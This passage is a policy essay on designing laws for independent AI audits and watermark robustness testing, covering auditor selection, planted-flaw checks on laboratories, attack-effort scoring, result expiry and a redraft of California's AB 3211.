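A legislature can decide who picks the testers, what they attack and which results the public sees, though it can't make a watermark unbreakable. Illinois has gone further than the states discussed so far. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026, and DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* explains that from January 2028, developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if they earned more than $500 million in the year before.

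However, the auditor checks whether the company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a lenient framework could pass easily. The company also picks the auditor. The rules below would make it harder for a weak product to pass.

### Who picks and pays the testers

To counter laboratory capture, a regulator would assign a laboratory to each product and pay it from a levy on AI companies. The best evidence for this rule is the Gujarat trial, in which a package of such reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Murdoch and colleagues suggest something similar for payment systems. They write that perhaps manufacturers should not be entirely free to choose the laboratory or the type and level of certification when people other than a system's owner have to rely on the certificate. A newspaper editor using a company's watermark detector has to rely on a certificate in the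 same way.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal clearinghouse to accredit auditors and assign them to audits. An industry fee would pay for it, but joining would be voluntary, so companies expecting a bad result could stay out. A compulsory levy would prevent that. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that an independent nonprofit run a pooled fund with advice from industry and civil society.

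The most detailed proposal comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, do not endorse any one way of paying auditors, because there is little evidence on the alternatives. They do think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention. (The paper has more than 40 contributors, who do not all endorse every part of it.)

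Testing is expensive. Patel says a Common Criteria evaluation costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that the lightest kind of AI audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000. A $1 million audit would be at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company covered by the Illinois audit rule, but a $300,000 audit would be 6% for a company earning $5 million, so the levy should rise with revenue. It should also cover computing costs. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, by the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI, the company under investigation, provided for free.

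A regulator may be slow or give in to political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. Choosing the laboratory by lot from those qualified would leave officials little room for favouritism. It would not prevent queues like those for FIPS 140 validation, so the law should let a company release a product marked "not yet tested" if the regulator misses a deadline.

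### Licences and planted flaws

A testing laboratory has little reason to avoid lenient work unless someone can revoke its licence. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. This body would set standards, inspect auditors' work and revoke accreditation. One method they suggest for inspections is to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

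California has taken a step in this direction with AB 1405, one of two AI auditing bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed, according to CIO Dive. The state must set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and let people report misconduct, according to the summary published by CalMatters. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering.

The California Chamber of Commerce called an earlier draft premature. Its representative, Laura Bennett, argued that there are no objective standards yet for judging AI auditors, so a register would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality", as Citizen Portal reports. The objection is serious because a register alone does not measure audit quality. Testing auditors on planted flaws could measure it.

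The regulator would prepare 20 products, plant one known weakness in each and send them to a laboratory as ordinary submissions. One watermark might disappear after a certain kind of edit, for instance, and one safeguard might ignore requests in a certain format. If the laboratory catches 12 of the 20, it has passed eight weak products, or 40%. Assuming that strong products pass 95% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a reader who began at even odds this confidence after a pass:

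0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.40) ≈ 70%

Twenty products are a small sample, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

| Planted products | Missed | Likely range for weak products' pass rate (95% confidence) | Reader's confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 19% to 64% | 60% to 83% |
| 100 | 40 | 30% to 50% | 65% to 76% |

A laboratory that caught 15 of 20 would look better than one that caught 12, but the range for its miss rate would be 9% to 49%, which overlaps heavily with the other's. A regulator should therefore not rank laboratories on one round of 20. It could suspend a laboratory that missed nearly everything and wait for several years of results before judging the rest.

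The estimate also depends on which flaws the regulator plants. If they were easy to find, every laboratory would look better than it is, so the regulator should copy flaws that earlier tests missed and outsiders found later. A laboratory has more chances to find at least one flaw in a product that has several. If it had an independent 40% chance of missing each of three flaws, it would miss all three only about 6% of the time. Real flaws in one product often have a common cause, so the chance of missing all three would probably be higher.

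Planting flaws works best when the regulator also assigns the tests. A laboratory that recognised a product with a planted flaw could test it more thoroughly than usual, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to pollute less during emissions tests. Such products are easier to disguise if the regulator sends the laboratory every product it tests.

The main drawback is cost. At $300,000 a test, 20 planted products would cost $6 million per laboratory. Hiding several flaws in each of a few products would be cheaper, but the results would be less independent.

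Revoking a licence could also leave too few testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of advanced AI. A regulator could limit the shortage by suspending a laboratory from one kind of test at a time. It could also recruit testers through open contests, as Kennedy and colleagues did when they picked theirs from the top scorers in a public exercise.

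### What testers attack and with what resources

The testing laboratory should choose the attacks, since a company that writes its own list can leave out the ones it expects to fail. California's voting machines passed checks against a federal standard but then failed under open-ended attacks. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own measures and to widen an audit when they find something unexpected.

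Open-ended tests are harder to compare, and companies will complain that one laboratory was harsher than another. The law could address this by requiring testers to run a common set of attacks on every product and then giving them time to try their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting the company correct factual errors in a draft report and putting its objections on record. They also suggest that testers register their questions and criteria for success before they see any results.

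A right to choose the attacks means little if the testers have only an afternoon. The law therefore needs a minimum budget. Suppose an attack takes m hours to find on average, and testers are equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance that a test lasting T hours misses it is:

e^(−T/m)

If an attack takes seven hours on average, a seven-hour test will miss it 37% of the time and a 21-hour test about 5% of the time. A useful rule is to give testers three times the average time of the attacks the law is meant to rule out. For attacks that average 40 hours, that means 120 hours of testing, which would cost $24,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, a small amount compared with the cost of the rest of an audit.

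Access matters as much as time. AVERI's four assurance levels give legislators a ready-made scale.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the system, with filters on or off | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Some internal data, safety records and staff interviews | Hidden systems and careful fraud | $1 million or more |
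| 3 | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff | Sophisticated deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Independent checks of hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

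These levels improve on the old Common Criteria grades in that a higher level covers more of the company as well as examining it more deeply. But they still grade the audit, not the product. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are terrible, so an advertisement that mentions only "level 2" would leave out the most important information, which is what the auditor concluded.

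Testers could report two results, one from testing as an ordinary customer and one from testing with full access, including internal documents and versions with the filters off. The gap between the results would show how much the product's robustness depends on secrecy. Reporting both would also address an objection companies may raise, that real attackers don't get full access.

### Effort instead of pass or fail

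The system that AISI broke in 10 minutes and the one it took more than seven hours to break would both have failed a pass/fail test. The test report should instead describe the easiest successful attack, so that readers can compare products.

A statute could start from the attack potential scale in the Common Criteria. The scores below apply that scale to removing an image watermark. They are illustrative judgements, because no scheme has published official ratings for these attacks.

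| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the picture through a ready-made image-editing model | A day: 0 | Layman: 0 | Public: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Standard: 0 | 0 | All five |
| Rebuilding a published research attack from its description | Two weeks: 2 | Expert: 6 | Public: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Specialised: 4 | 12 | 3, 4 and 5 |
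| Developing a new attack with limited use of the detector | A month: 4 | Expert: 6 | Public: 0 | Moderate: 4 | Specialised: 4 | 18 | 4 and 5 |
| The same, but also needing confidential design documents | A month: 4 | Expert: 6 | Sensitive: 7 | Moderate: 4 | Specialised: 4 | 25 | None |

A watermark's score is that of the lowest-scoring attack that removes it. If a ready-made model can erase the watermark, it scores 0, however well it resists experts. If those models fail but the published research attack works, it scores 12. Restricting access to the detector raises the scores only of attacks that need its output, and some of the best removal methods don't need it.

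The scale leaves out information a reader needs, including the success rate, the damage to the picture and the cost of repeating the attack on a thousand more pictures. A full result might read, "One expert removed the mark from 94 of 100 pictures after two weeks' work, with no visible damage, and each further picture cost three cents." An editor could use this to judge whether a particular forger was likely to have removed the mark.

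Results of this kind face a legal objection. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations*, part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, cites a commenter who wanted AI audits to stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, in case courts hold auditors liable for false assurance. But a laboratory should find it easier to defend a record of what its testers did than a claim that a product is robust.

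### Expiry, publication and outside attackers

Results should expire on a fixed date, or sooner if somebody finds a better attack, as Murdoch and colleagues proposed for payment terminals. The five-year limit for European EUCC certificates would be far too long for a watermark that next year's image models may erase. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that automatically lose their status when the model version, its safety settings or other conditions they were based on change.

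AI companies update their products so often that none would stay certified for long if every update voided the test result. Brundage and colleagues concede that nobody agrees on which changes should trigger a new review. A workable compromise would be to rerun known attacks automatically after each update, and to repeat the open-ended test every year or after a serious new attack. A product that receives a security patch should keep its old result provisionally, so that customers do not have to choose between the tested version and the safer one.

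The regulator should publish every test that begins, including those that the product failed or the laboratory never finished. Otherwise a company could keep testing until it got the result it wanted. If a weak product has a 40% chance of passing each test, its chance of passing at least one of three is:

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

A reader who saw only the passing result should then be about 56% confident, not 70%. Registering each test before it starts would expose this practice.

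To limit how much published failures help attackers, regulators could release the type of attack, its cost and its success rate immediately, but withhold the method until the company has had time to fix the flaw. California did much the same with its voting machines. Some flaws can't be fixed, such as flaws in watermarks on pictures already in circulation, so the regulator would need the power to extend the delay.

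Outsiders often find what laboratories miss, as they did with ROCA, DUHK and EUCLEAK. AI researchers who probe a product may lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. AB 3211 might have added another risk, because AGORA's copy of the bill bans tools designed mainly to remove provenance data (information about where content came from) in a way likely to deceive consumers. A researcher publishing a removal program might have worried about that clause, though the deception condition would probably have protected most academic work.

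Brundage and colleagues recommend a legal "safe harbor" that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans. It would apply only to people who report flaws responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. These conditions would exclude a criminal who sold an attack or used it on real victims, which addresses the worry companies will have about criminals posing as researchers. Companies could also promise this protection in their terms of service before any law requires it.

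A bounty would give outsiders a reason to look for flaws, and the levy could fund rewards like those Drimer and colleagues proposed for certified products. An unclaimed bounty is weak evidence of robustness unless the regulator knows how many people tried and for how long, so entrants should record their hours.

### The AB 3211 clause, redrafted

The last version of AB 3211 let companies test their own watermarks and did not require them to disclose trade secrets, even in their reports to the state. The redraft below keeps the bill's two subjects, watermark removal and false watermarks, but changes most of the rest. Its numbers are starting points that the regulator could revise.

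| Redrafted clause | What the change does |
|---|---|
| Before releasing a watermark, after any major change to it and at least once a year, a company must submit the watermark and its public detector for testing. | AB 3211 required a test only for a new marking method. Annual tests limit attack drift, and testing the public detector prevents a company from submitting a better one. |
| The regulator draws a licensed laboratory by lot and pays it from a levy on AI companies. | The company can no longer choose a lenient tester, or act as its own. |
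| The laboratory chooses the attacks. It must cover ordinary processing, deliberate removal and false marks, and spend at least 200 expert hours on attacks designed for this watermark. | AB 3211 relied on federal guidelines and set no minimum effort. If 200 hours produce no successful attack, testers can largely rule out one that takes less than about 67 hours on average. |
| The laboratory may see design documents and must report separately what it achieved without them. | Trade secrets no longer limit the test, though the laboratory must keep them confidential. |
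| The detector may raise no more than one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked items, at one fixed setting for all tests. | The company can't improve its removal results by making the detector oversensitive, or switch settings between the removal and forgery tests. |
| The report must give the time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment behind the easiest successful attack of each type, with its success rate, its cost per item and the damage it does. | Readers learn how hard the watermark is to beat. AB 3211 asked only for material, systemic failures. |
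| The regulator publishes a summary within 30 days, even if the test is incomplete, and may delay details that would help attackers. | Under AB 3211, only academic institutions could ask for a summary, and the company could refuse. |
| A result lapses after a year, or 60 days after the regulator confirms a substantially easier attack, unless the company has submitted the watermark for retesting. | Old results can't stay in advertisements after attackers have overtaken them. |
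| A company may rely on its supplier's test only if it uses the same version and settings. | AB 3211 allowed reliance on a supplier's test without this condition. |
| If a layman can remove or fake the mark within a day, the company must display a warning beside its detector's results. | A bad result has a consequence even without a pass mark, and the warning reaches the people who rely on the detector. |
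| The regulator must send planted flaws to each laboratory, publish the results and suspend or revoke licences for persistently poor work. | The public gets an estimate of how often weak products pass. |
| Good-faith researchers who report flaws privately first are safe from lawsuits and account bans, and the levy pays for bounties. | Attackers whom neither the company nor the regulator chose can check the official result. |

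Companies would probably fight the warning harder than any other provision, because many of today's watermarks would need one. The warning might also encourage casual users to try removing the marks. But people are most likely to misread a clean result if they don't know how easily someone can produce one.

### Alternatives to a mandate

An insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money, so it has a better reason than most auditors to want an accurate test. It can also adjust a premium faster than a legislature can amend a law. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) suggests that insurers and business customers could create demand for audits without a mandate. Brundage and colleagues also want governments to quickly decide which AI harms insurers may exclude, and to require that advanced AI companies selling to them carry explicit AI coverage.

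This argument is strong for ordinary business losses. Brundage and colleagues themselves think insurance suits the risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing it. Watermarks pose a further problem, because removing the mark also removes the evidence of whose system made a fake. The victim may never learn whom to sue, so no insurer would pay a claim or have much reason to test the watermark.

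California and New York rely mostly on disclosure rather than testing. Disclosure is cheap, takes effect quickly and doesn't commit the law to test methods that may soon be out of date. It can also expose a company that promises very little. But the law firm Akerman points out that neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework. Readers of a robustness figure also can't tell how hard anyone tried to break the product.

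**Voluntary testing.** Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* supports a system in which governments set safety outcomes, licensed private organisations check whether products achieve them, and companies opt in to gain trust and legal clarity. Willing companies may give testers better access than reluctant ones, and competing verifiers may develop better methods than a government would. California's SB 813, the other bill that Newsom signed, sets up a voluntary system like this, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office.

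Competition among verifiers could reward the most lenient one, as Anderson and Fuloria describe with school exams. The companies most eager for legal clarity may be those with the most to hide, as happened with some website seals. Voluntary promises can also be vague. The White House accord, for example, sets no deadline for the auditors hired under it to finish their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

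Some opponents argue that the law should not require testing until methods mature. The California Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument against the auditor register, and the industry coalition that opposed AB 3211 made another. At its strongest, the argument is that a bad compulsory test may be worse than none, because it gives weak products an official pass, diverts skilled testers into paperwork, and imposes costs that protect large companies from small rivals. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, also warn against locking in immature practices. Virginia has chosen to study the question first. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* explains that a new law there directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license auditors.

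Concern about cost is a reason to start with large companies, but nobody can learn how many weak products the tests miss without running some. A legislature could require testing and publication of the results for three years, without making approval depend on them. The mandate would then end unless the legislature voted to renew it. By that time, the legislature would have results from products with deliberately planted flaws. If laboratories still passed most of those products, it should let the mandate lapse.
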